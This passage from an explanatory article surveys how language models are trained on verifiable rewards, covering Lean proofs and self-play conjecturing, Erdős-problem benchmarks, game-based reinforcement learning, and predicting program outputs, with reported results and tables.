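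Newer models surely translate better than that 7-billion-parameter one, but people still check important statements. When Epoch AI used AI to translate 18 conjectures for a test in August 2026, the mathematician Thomas Bloom reviewed each one. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) still warned that errors might remain and said the organisation was seeking more expert review.

Sometimes a problem stated in English has no single correct formal translation. Erdős problem 741 concerns the density of sets of numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that a set contains. That share may never approach a single value as the numbers get larger, so mathematicians distinguish exact, upper and lower density. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the agent that worked through the 353 statements disproved one part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version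 for lower density is still open.

A bad translation does much less harm when the problem is used for training than when someone claims to have solved it. `too_easy` is a true statement with a valid proof, so a model that proves it learns something correct, though not much. If the translated statement is false, AlphaProof can earn its reward by disproving it. The developer does lose control over difficulty, since a supposedly hard problem may have become trivial or impossible.

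### Statements that a model invents

A model that writes its own theorems directly in Lean avoids translation. STP (Self-play Theorem Prover), which Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma introduced in 2025, gives language models two roles. *Bourbaki* (2025) and *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describe its self-play loop.

1. A conjecturer proposes new statements.
2. A prover tries to prove them, along with the theorems in its original training set.
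3. The prover trains on the proofs that succeed.
4. The conjecturer trains to produce statements that the current prover can only just prove.

The conjecturer therefore has to produce statements that the prover proves at a low but nonzero rate, and these statements must get harder as the prover improves. Minimo, a 2024 system, goes further by learning to prove theorems from scratch. Its conjecturer can write only well-formed statements, and its prover uses Monte Carlo tree search.

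Self-play in theorem proving differs from self-play in chess. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* points out that most theory about self-play concerns opponents, whereas a conjecturer and a prover cooperate. A stronger chess opponent automatically poses harder problems, but a conjecturer has no opponent and can settle into a narrow range of statements. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to cluster on a few topics even when it starts from varied examples. Training can also become unstable because the data keep changing.

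### Whether a theorem is worth proving

Branwen objected that no checker can tell a valuable new theorem from ugly, worthless ones. Another commenter replied that even tautologies are useful practice, and later results support this as far as proving skill is concerned. Few of the problem variants that AlphaProof practises on would interest a mathematician, yet they helped it solve olympiad problems that its ordinary search had failed to solve.

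But dull theorems help only if proving them exercises something the model needs, and difficulty alone doesn't guarantee that. If a prover can prove each of ten unrelated statements three times out of four, it will prove all ten joined with "and" about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), so the combined statement counts as barely provable. Proving it gives the model practice in avoiding mistakes but no new idea. A conjecturer rewarded only for difficulty could keep producing such statements indefinitely.

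A lemma's usefulness is easier to score than its interest once there is a target theorem. The lemma is useful if a prover can prove the target with it but not without it, which a program can test. Someone still has to choose the target, though efforts to automate that choice go back decades. Siemion Fajtlowicz published a paper in 1988 on the conjectures of a program called Graffiti, and *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) explores the idea that a program could learn what makes mathematics interesting.

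For now, the people who need such judgements ask mathematicians. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a collection of open problems sorted by expert opinion into tiers of significance. Bloom, who picked the problems for a separate Epoch test, calls his selection very personal and subjective. Seven of his 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets (sets in which all sums of two members are different), a favourite topic of his.

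A reward for proving or disproving a fixed statement also gives no credit for some valuable results. Adamczewski and Bloom give the example of a proof that a conjecture implies a famous open problem such as the Collatz conjecture. Mathematicians might see no need for further work on the conjecture after that, but the proof would receive no reward. They also cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that the statements of crucial lemmas are often much harder to discover than to prove. So Branwen's objection holds for research as a whole, though it was never much of an obstacle to training a good prover.

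### Problems that nobody had solved

LGS predicted that models would stall near the hardest problems that people can write and answer. Open problems test this well because nobody could have given the model the answer.

Bloom's website lists 1,217 problems posed by Erdős, of which 652 were unsolved in August 2026. Many are obscure, and some that AI systems solved needed only a small change to a known technique. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom therefore chose 68 conjectures that he considered difficult and interesting enough for a solution to merit a paper in a high-level journal. Fifty of the Lean statements came from Formal Conjectures, and Bloom reviewed the translations of the other 18. A model has to prove each conjecture or its negation in Lean, and a separate checker confirms that the model hasn't altered the statement.

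Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra reached a total of five in further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

One of the five is Erdős problem 1, which dates from 1931. The task is to choose n different positive whole numbers so that no two subsets have the same sum, while keeping the largest number, N, as small as possible. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, and 3, 5, 6 and 7 do slightly better. Powers of two give N = 2ⁿ⁻¹, and Erdős conjectured that N could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that N can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes if n is large enough. Two attempts succeeded, costing $405 and $1,384,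 and two others failed.

By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 between them, according to Epoch AI's results page for the test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a large OpenAI release that month.

These results are strong evidence against a cap at the level of the people who write the answers, because Astra solved problems that the leading experts had not, whatever problems it trained on. People still supplied all the questions, though. Astra also failed every attempt at 63 of the 68 conjectures, so a weaker version of LGS's forecast may still hold, in which progress slows as problems get further from anything the model has practised on.

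### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI decided which results were significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so dividing 372 by 4,000 would not give a success rate.

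About 42% of the main results in the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest depended on ordinary checking, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in under 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in one paper that also affected the other two, and reports that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts. Lean would catch a sign error that breaks an argument.

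Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to turn out to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Others complained about the writing. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

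It is unclear who chose the problems. Some were very specific or went against expert opinion, and several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. They suggested that the model had generated them itself. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this, according to Infobae. If the mathematicians are right, a model is already finding some of its own research problems, and there is much less reason for LGS's worry about a shortage of human questions.

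Even a Lean proof needs some further checking. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written paper. Someone who reads the paper is therefore not reading the argument that Lean checked. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

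Petropolitan forecast that Google researchers would probably automate formalization within a year or two. The timing was about right, though OpenAI automated it too. Its model took 17 hours to formalize and verify the Navier–Stokes solution.

We don't know whether rewarding formal proofs, as Demski proposed, produced the ability, because OpenAI has not published how it trained these models. In May 2026, OpenAI said that a general-purpose reasoning model, rather than a system trained specifically for mathematics, had disproved another Erdős conjecture, the unit distance conjecture. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's account of ten further results in August, which is that the model found the arguments first and formalized them afterwards. The models may or may not have had some reward from Lean in training.

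### Mathematics that Lean's library doesn't cover

The proof of the unit distance result is 18 pages long in English. Its Lean version is 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the argument uses a deep theorem that Mathlib lacked, so the formal proof had to derive it from first principles. In training, a model that found the 18-page argument but couldn't formally prove the missing theorem would get zero reward. This problem shrinks over time because later proofs can cite any theorem that someone has already formalized.

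Missing definitions are a more basic obstacle, because without them nobody can state the theorem in Lean. A model could write the definitions, but a translation error is worse in a definition than in a single theorem. Lean will accept a definition that is slightly wrong, and every theorem that uses it will be about something other than what the author intended.

Training data collected in this way will favour subjects whose problems are easy to state. Erdős's problems mostly concern whole numbers, graphs and points in the plane, and many can be stated in one line of Lean. Epoch AI cautions that they are not representative of all mathematics, so a model's score on them may overestimate its ability in a field whose basic objects nobody has yet defined in Lean.

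## Training on game wins

Demski's second proposal was to reward models for winning text-based video games. A game engine can judge the result and provide the practice situations, so people don't have to supply thousands of problems, as they do for Lean. How easily a model learns this way depends heavily on whether the game has an opponent.

### Games with and without an opponent

In self-play, a model's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. Both sides are about equally strong, so each wins about half of the decisive games, whether the model is a beginner or an expert. A win or loss carries the most information, one bit, when the two are equally likely.

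Not all of that information concerns skill. A coin toss also provides a full bit, and in poker much of the result depends on the cards. Another problem is that two players who make no mistakes at tic-tac-toe always draw, so a model that has mastered the game gets the same result every time and stops learning from it.

A single-player game doesn't get easier for a weak player. In a text adventure such as Zork, the player explores by typing commands and may need hundreds of correct ones to reach the end. A beginner almost never finishes, so a reward given only for finishing is nearly always zero.

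Lucky wins can be very rare in small puzzle games like those described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), where the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In one game, random moves beat the easy first level once in 355 tries. The designers generally accepted a level only if random play beat it no more than once in 10,000 tries. If five later levels each just met that limit, a random player would finish the whole game about once in 4 × 10²² attempts. Language models do better than random play, but the calculation shows why a reward after each level is much easier to learn from than a single reward at the end.

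### Which move earned the result

A model usually solves a mathematics problem in one long answer, while a game takes many turns. Training on a game works like this.

1. The game engine describes the current position in text.
2. The model writes a chain of thought and then an action, such as "move left".
3. The engine carries out the action and describes the new position, which the program adds to the model's input.
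4. The model and engine take turns in this way until the game ends or the model reaches a turn limit.
5. The engine reports the result, and the training program updates the model.

The hard part of the fifth step is credit assignment, or working out which moves led to the result. GRPO gives every move in a game the same advantage, just as it does for every step in a written solution.

It can take many games to tell good moves from bad ones by averaging results. If one move gives a 55% chance of winning and another gives 50%, a program using only wins and losses would need about 800 games with each move before the difference was twice its standard error. In a long game, the same position may never come up that often, so the model has to learn habits that help in many positions.

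Some older algorithms, including PPO (proximal policy optimization), train a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. PPO can use these predictions to assign credit move by move. If the critic's prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.7 after a move, that move gets credit for roughly 0.3, even if the model loses later. But the critic has to learn from the same few game results.

### Training that improves and then collapses

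*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO and PPO on four tasks. In Bandit, the model chooses between two options with random payouts. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. In Frozen Lake, it crosses an icy grid where it sometimes slips. WebShop is a simulated shopping website. The model for the first three tasks had only 0.5 billion parameters, and the WebShop model had 3 billion.

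In each round of training, the model made 16 attempts from each of 8 starting positions. Each attempt could last at most 5 turns and 10 actions. The program added up any rewards during the attempt and used the total to update the model, so the model was not trained on wins alone. The program also subtracted 0.1 for an answer in the wrong format.

On Bandit and Sokoban, performance improved and then collapsed. In Bandit, the model at first reasoned in varied ways about what each option's name suggested, but later wrote the same few phrases every time. Wang and colleagues call this an echo trap, because the model keeps training on its own increasingly repetitive text. PPO collapsed later than GRPO on these two tasks. GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, probably because slipping makes a position's value hard to predict. Both methods worked on WebShop, where the model already did well at the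 start.

The variation in rewards between attempts often fell before performance did. With PPO on Frozen Lake, variation dropped sharply at about step 40, and the average reward collapsed at about step 90. On Bandit, variation reached its lowest point at about step 70 and the average reward peaked at about step 120. Sudden large updates, from which training was unlikely to recover, began at about step 170.

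Low variation in rewards might be harmful partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can give a trivial difference as much effect as a win or a loss. Suppose 16 attempts all fail and one also has the wrong format, so its reward is −0.1 while the others get 0. The badly formatted attempt gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as if it had been the only failure alongside fifteen successes. This can't be the whole explanation, since PPO also collapsed.

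Wang and colleagues' main remedy is to train only on the starting positions where rewards vary most. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping the top 75% extended stable training from 100 steps to 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented the collapse. Their final method, StarPO-S, keeps the top 25%, uses a critic, and allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens. It delayed collapse and improved final performance, though GRPO benefited less from the filtering than PPO did.

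Wang and colleagues attribute the instability to training over several turns. But training also collapsed on Bandit, which has only one turn, so repetitive data and a very small model may be part of the cause.

Success at Sokoban also depended on how many actions the model could take in each turn. It rose from 12.1% with one action to 33.6% with six, then fell to 22.3% with seven. The model learned faster when each update used fresh attempts than when each batch was reused for five or ten updates. Even with the best setting, the model failed about two thirds of small Sokoban puzzles.

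The model's reasoning also became much shorter. On Sokoban, the average chain of thought fell from 307 tokens to 105 after 100 steps and 90 after 200. Removing the chain of thought barely changed the success rate on ordinary Sokoban, from 21.5% to 20.7%. It raised the rate from 18.8% to 26.2% on a version with different symbols, but lowered the score on Bandit from 100% to 81%. So rewarding wins doesn't train a model to reason at length if short answers win just as often.

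### Self-play on three short games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoided the shortage of wins by using two-player games. One model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. Kuhn poker has only three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip, gets one card and can bet one more. Rewards came only at the end of each game: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

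One side of a game may be easier to win from, so Liu and colleagues keep a separate running average of the reward for each side of each game and subtract it from the result. If the first player at tic-tac-toe averages +0.3 and the second −0.3, a win has an advantage of +0.7 for the first player and +1.3 for the second. A draw counts as slightly bad for the first player and slightly good for the second.

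Without this correction, the model stopped reasoning. Its answers shrank from about 2,000 characters to little more than "bet", and its scores on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the correction, its answers stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters and its scores rose from 40% to 47%. So the decline that Wang and colleagues saw in Sokoban isn't inevitable, at least in these short games.

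Training took 400 steps on eight H100 chips. Liu and colleagues then tested the models on eight sets of mathematics and general reasoning problems, none of which had appeared in the training. As a control, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Starting model | Before (%) | After imitation (%) | After self-play (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
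| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

These gains are surprisingly large for such simple games, but they were mostly in the three base models, which gained 8 to 10.5 points. The two models that had already been through further training gained only 2.0 and 1.4. A base model can improve just by learning to follow instructions and finish its answers, and a game may teach that as well as any other training. At a dice game that wasn't part of the training, the base model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.2% of the time, while an ordinary instruction-tuned model did so 97.6% of the time.

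The imitation control partly answers this objection, because it should also teach a model to follow instructions and finish its answers. Self-play still scored 4.8 points higher than the control on the smaller Qwen model and 3.5 points higher on the larger one. So playing probably helps, but by much less than the headline gain of 10.5 points.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learned general ways of reasoning. For example, a player with a jack in Kuhn poker must work out that calling a bet will lose two chips while folding will lose only one. Comparing cases this way is also useful in mathematics. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label reasoning patterns in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, while calculations of expected value appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions.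 These results fit their explanation but don't show that the games caused the improvement in mathematics.

### Opponents and rules that are too narrow

Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that never changed. A model that played against random moves did not improve on the reasoning tests. A model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite increased its win rate from 0% at step 16 to 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. They conclude that it had learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses.

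In self-play, the model's win rate against its version from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50.9% and 52.3%. These evenly matched games don't show that the model was improving. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who switches from rock to paper to scissors and back beats their previous strategy each time without becoming harder for anyone else to beat. A model that plays only itself may also never face strategies it doesn't think of. Finding out whether it has improved requires testing it against outside opponents.

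Those tests show that some of the skill depends closely on particular rules. The table gives percentage win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which none of these models had trained against.

| Trained on | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No games (base model) | 17.5 | 21.5 | 15.6 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 56.6 | 24.4 | 30.5 |
| Kuhn poker | 31.0 | 48.5 | 28.7 |
| Negotiation | 27.7 | 16.8 | 39.1 |
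| All three | 54.3 | 53.9 | 33.2 |
| Random moves (no model) | 24.5 | 31.3 | 8.2 |

The models trained only on tic-tac-toe or only on negotiation did worse than random moves at Kuhn poker. Training on poker helped more with mathematics tests than training on tic-tac-toe or negotiation helped with poker. One possible reason is that the base model has already learned much mathematics and only has to get better at using it, while a new game also requires knowledge of its rules and tactics. Training on all three games produced one model that could play them all, but it was weaker at negotiation than the model trained only on negotiation.

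Later work tries to address these weaknesses. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that a reward at the end of a game reinforces a rule such as "King beats Queen" as much as a general method such as listing the cases and calculating expected value. It therefore selectively reinforces games in which the model's reasoning appears general. This requires judging the reasoning, which a game engine can't do. *GameSmith* (2026) instead generates new games for self-play.

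*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes updating the model during play as inefficient when the reward comes only at the end, so its method records complete matches before training on them. This saves computation, but the model then trains on games played by an older version of itself, which *RAGEN*'s results suggest can slow learning.

### Missing knowledge in chess

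Chess is a much harder test than tic-tac-toe. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on chess puzzles. The experiment rewarded single moves rather than won games, which avoided having to assign credit over a whole game. The model read a position and a list of legal moves, reasoned in words and chose a move. The training set contained 19,200 positions.

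The researchers compared two rewards. The sparse reward was 1 for the puzzle's best move and 0 for any other. The dense reward was a separate chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after the move. That network had learned from 15 billion moves rated by Stockfish and could solve 95.4% of puzzles.

Suppose the model suggests four wrong moves, and the network estimates their winning chances at 70%, 50%, 40% and 10%. The sparse reward is zero for all four, so the model learns nothing. With the dense reward, it learns to prefer the 70% move even though it hasn't yet found the best one. This makes the feedback more useful, but the model is then learning from an expert rather than discovering good moves by winning.

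The dense reward generally worked better. With the sparse reward, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B failed completely. But even with the dense reward, all the models levelled off at about 25 to 30% of puzzles solved. Hwang and colleagues say human experts solve 60 to 80%.

To test whether the models needed better examples of reasoning, Hwang and colleagues first trained two of them on 1,000 explanations written by OpenAI's o3. The models then wrote more thorough analyses, but further reinforcement learning brought their accuracy no higher than before, and Llama's fell.

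The researchers' explanation is that the models didn't know enough about chess. They gave each starting model a position and one to five moves and asked it to write down the resulting position. All six versions scored 0%, and a model that can't keep track of the board for a few moves can't plan reliably, whatever reward it receives. On another test, which asked for the better of two moves, the instruction-tuned versions scored between 52.0% and 53.7%, barely above guessing.

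This is plausible, and Hwang and colleagues cite another result that supports it. ChessLLM, a language model trained on 20 billion tokens of complete games, reached 1788 Elo without search, which is strong amateur play. But their own experiment doesn't isolate the cause. They would need to train one copy of the same model on much more chess text, then train both copies with the same reward and compare their limits. The small models and the modest number of positions may also have contributed to the limit they found.

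The result suggests that a modest amount of RLVR won't teach a language model a complex game from scratch. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning can never teach a model knowledge it lacks, since AlphaZero began with random parameters and learned chess from its own games, using search and thousands of chips. Developers can get much further, at much lower cost, by first giving the language model games to imitate, just as Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof on human proofs before rewarding it for its own.

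### Finishing a text adventure

The games closest to Demski's wording are text adventures, and models were still poor at finishing them in 2025. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on 25 commercial games, mostly from the 1980s, including *Zork* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. These games can take a person more than 30 hours to finish. Each model had one run of up to 500 commands per game and could return to any earlier point. In a separate run, it also received the official hint booklets, which give increasingly explicit clues.

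| Model | Progress without hints (%) | Games finished | Progress with hints (%) | Games finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 0 | 70.0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 0 | 68.0 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2 | 0 | 61.4 | 3 |
| o3 | 30.9 | 0 | 60.4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.2 | 0 | 23.8 | 0 |

The models made 550 attempts without hints and never finished a game, so a model training on those attempts with a reward only for finishing would have learned nothing. Yet GPT-5 got more than a third of the way through the average game. A reward for winning would ignore the many useful things the models did.

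When Phan and colleagues raised the limit from 500 to 800 commands, GPT-5's progress without hints rose only from 37.8% to 41.2%. One reason the gain was small is that the model's input gets longer with every turn and can exceed 100,000 tokens. Models then misremembered what they had done, such as where they had dropped a matchbook in *Zork I*. In *Wishbringer*, most of them climbed a cliff and couldn't get back down, though they only had to reverse the directions already in their input. They also became more likely to repeat old actions instead of trying something new. So wins are rarer in longer games, because the model has to get more steps right and becomes less reliable as it goes.

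Training on the points that most of these games award would give a model feedback before it wins, but Phan and colleagues found that points are often given for exploring or replaying the game rather than for progress towards the end. *The Witness* also has as many as 30 different endings. They therefore measured progress by marking the essential puzzles in each game by hand. A model could train on those checkpoints instead of wins and get far more feedback, but someone would have to mark them for every new game.

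A developer could also help a model get its first wins by saving a game just before the end, having the model finish it, and then moving the starting point back. This is similar to how AdaBack reveals part of a written solution, and it works only if someone has already solved the game.

A newer model, Claude Opus 5, has finished a small text adventure. In derekjames's *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, a blogger describes the homemade game, which has ten rooms, three keys and a room that rotates. According to *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, Opus 5 was the first model to finish it with his software, which made the model state and revise hypotheses and kept a map of causes and effects. Finishing one small game is weak evidence that a model could finish a 30-hour one, but the model could not simply have memorized the solution, because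 the game was new. Memorization is harder to rule out with old games. Affine Layer's *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?*, which tests models on *Zork I*, notes that they have probably trained on transcripts of it.

Models also seem to gain little from replaying a long game. Epoch AI had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a card game, up to 30 times. The models could take notes and knew that only the final 20% of their games would count. Their scores did not improve and stayed far below an expert's 20 out of 21. Their parameters didn't change between games, so this tested learning from notes rather than reinforcement learning.

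All of these are tests of finished models. They show how rare wins would be at the start of training, but not how far a model could get if a developer rewarded it only for completing a full-length adventure.

### Winning unfamiliar games

The biggest recent progress in games is on ARC-AGI-3. Its 135 games are played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, with no words or instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps 110 of them private so that developers can't train on them. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a good human player. If the human finishes a level in 10 actions and the model takes 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. Later levels count for more.

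*ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the benchmark's release in March 2026, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the newer model scored 62.7% on one test set-up and 99.9% on another. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

The two scores come from runs with different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a game. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses the history when it gets too long. The Standard run cost about $26,000, and the better run with the adapter cost about $19,000.

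For Astra, the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no extra reasoning, compared with 62.7% with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, so the like-for-like improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes similar, earlier gains with Sol from keeping the model's reasoning and compressing long histories.

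These harness effects fit the failures in *TextQuests*, where models lost track of what they had done. Some of a model's trouble with long games evidently comes from how the surrounding software handles its memory, and developers can fix that part without training the model on wins.

Astra's results also show that a language model can now win unfamiliar games that people find easy, so poor scores from 2025 are a bad guide to what current models can do. But they don't show that training on wins produced this skill. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. That work could have included games. The ARC Prize Foundation recognizes that developers might train on large numbers of similar synthetic games, and tries to discount the resulting gains. Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorizing them, but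 doesn't show which earlier training taught it to play.

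## Training on predicting what code outputs

Demski's third proposal was to reward a model for correctly predicting what code outputs. The model reads a program and an input and works out the result without running the program. An interpreter, the software that executes code, then provides the right answer. Almost any program that runs can become a training problem, so nobody has to state theorems or provide an opponent.

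### Tracing a short program

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, uses this Python function as an example:

```
def f(a, b):
    y = a
    for i in range(b):
        y += y * i
    return y
```

The loop runs b times, with i counting up from 0, and each pass adds y × i to y. A model can predict f(1, 3) by writing down the value of each variable after each line.

| Line | i | y afterwards |
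|---|---|---|
| `y = a` | none yet | 1 |
| `y += y * i` | 0 | 1 + 1 × 0 = 1 |
| `y += y * i` | 1 | 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 |
| `y += y * i` | 2 | 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 |
| `return y` | 2 | 6 |

The answer is 6. A model that thought i counted from 1 to 3 would answer 24 and get no reward.

Researchers studied this task long before reasoning models existed. In *Learning to Execute* (2014), Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever trained a neural network to read short programs one character at a time and write the result. In 2021, researchers at Google had language models write intermediate values in a "scratchpad" before answering, which made them better at predicting what programs output. The usual test today is CRUXEval (2024), which has 800 short Python functions and two tasks. In one, the model predicts a function's output from its input, and in the other it finds an input that would produce a given output.

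Scores on the output half have risen quickly. *SemCoder* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5-Turbo got 49.4% when it answered without reasoning. *CWM* (2025) reports 94.3% for Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta.

### A model that sets its own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model both write and solve its training problems. Their system, Absolute Zero Reasoner, starts from a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged. It then repeats this loop.

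1. The model sees a few of its earlier problems and writes a new program and an input, with instructions to make them different.
2. Python runs the program. The system discards it if it produces an error, returns nothing, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. The system stores the program, the input and the output together.
4. The system hides one of the three, and the same model tries to work it out.
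5. Python checks the answer, and the system updates the model both as a writer of problems and as a solver.

There are three kinds of problem, depending on what the system hides.

| The model has to find | What it sees | How Python checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The output | The program and the input | Compares it with the real output |
| An input | The program and the output | Runs the program on it and compares the outputs |
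| A program | A description and half of a set of input–output pairs | Runs it on the other half |

Any input that produces the right output counts as correct, even if it differs from the original. Hiding half of the input-output pairs stops the model from writing a program that just lists the answers it has seen.

When the model writes a problem, its reward depends on how often it can then solve it. The reward is zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Otherwise, it is 1 minus the share of successes, so one success in eight attempts earns 0.875 and four earn 0.5. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, although the formula pays most for problems that the model barely solves. The two descriptions are closer than they look. If the model has a chance p of solving a problem and the system makes n attempts, the expected reward is

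(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ,

because a very hard problem usually produces no successes at all. With eight attempts, the expected reward is 0.07 at p = 0.01, peaks at 0.65 near p = 0.26 and falls to 0.5 at p = 0.5.

Unlike GRPO, which compares attempts at a single problem, the training rule compares each reward with the average for the same kind of problem and the same role (writer or solver). The model therefore gets a training signal even if it fails every attempt at a problem. The drawback is that a correct answer to an easy problem counts as much as a correct answer to a hard one.

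Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on writing code and on mathematics, though they had taken no training problems from either. These are the average scores, in percent.

| Starting model | Coding before | Coding after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 55.2 | 27.5 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
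| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |

Practice with code improved mathematics scores more than coding scores, probably in part because base models do badly on mathematics tests for reasons unrelated to mathematics, as with the base models that improved by playing tic-tac-toe and poker. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the same base model, scores 37.0% in mathematics, only 1.4 points below the model trained with Absolute Zero.

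The same issue affects the paper's most striking comparison, that six models trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. Four of the six started from the instruction-tuned version and had less room to improve. The other two started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than the 15.2 points Absolute Zero added to the same model. Absolute Zero also did about as well in mathematics as SimpleRL-Zoo, which started from Qwen2.5-7B and reached 38.5% after training on 8,500 mathematics problems.

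### How much came from predicting outputs

Demski proposed only the task of predicting outputs. Zhao and colleagues ran versions of the training on Qwen2.5-7B that show roughly what this task contributes.

| Training | Coding (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 27.5 |
| Predicting outputs | 54.6 | 32.0 |
| Predicting outputs and inputs | 54.2 | 33.3 |
| All three tasks | 55.2 | 38.4 |
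| All three, rewarding only the solver | 54.8 | 36.0 |
| All three, without showing earlier problems | 54.4 | 33.1 |

Predicting outputs alone produced most of the gain in coding (2.6 points out of 3.2) but less than half of the gain in mathematics (4.5 out of 10.9). Adding the task of writing programs helped mathematics most. Rewarding the model for writing good problems added only 2.4 points in mathematics, while showing it earlier problems so that it would write different ones added 5.3. Variety may therefore matter more than exact difficulty. These differences are small and come from one 7-billion-parameter model, so they are only a rough guide.

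### Learning from explanations and traces

Absolute Zero Reasoner learns to follow a program only from whether its answers are right or wrong. Other developers show the model how to do it; CodeI/O, from 2025, teaches models to predict inputs and outputs using explanations in ordinary language, according to *StepCodeReasoner* (2026).

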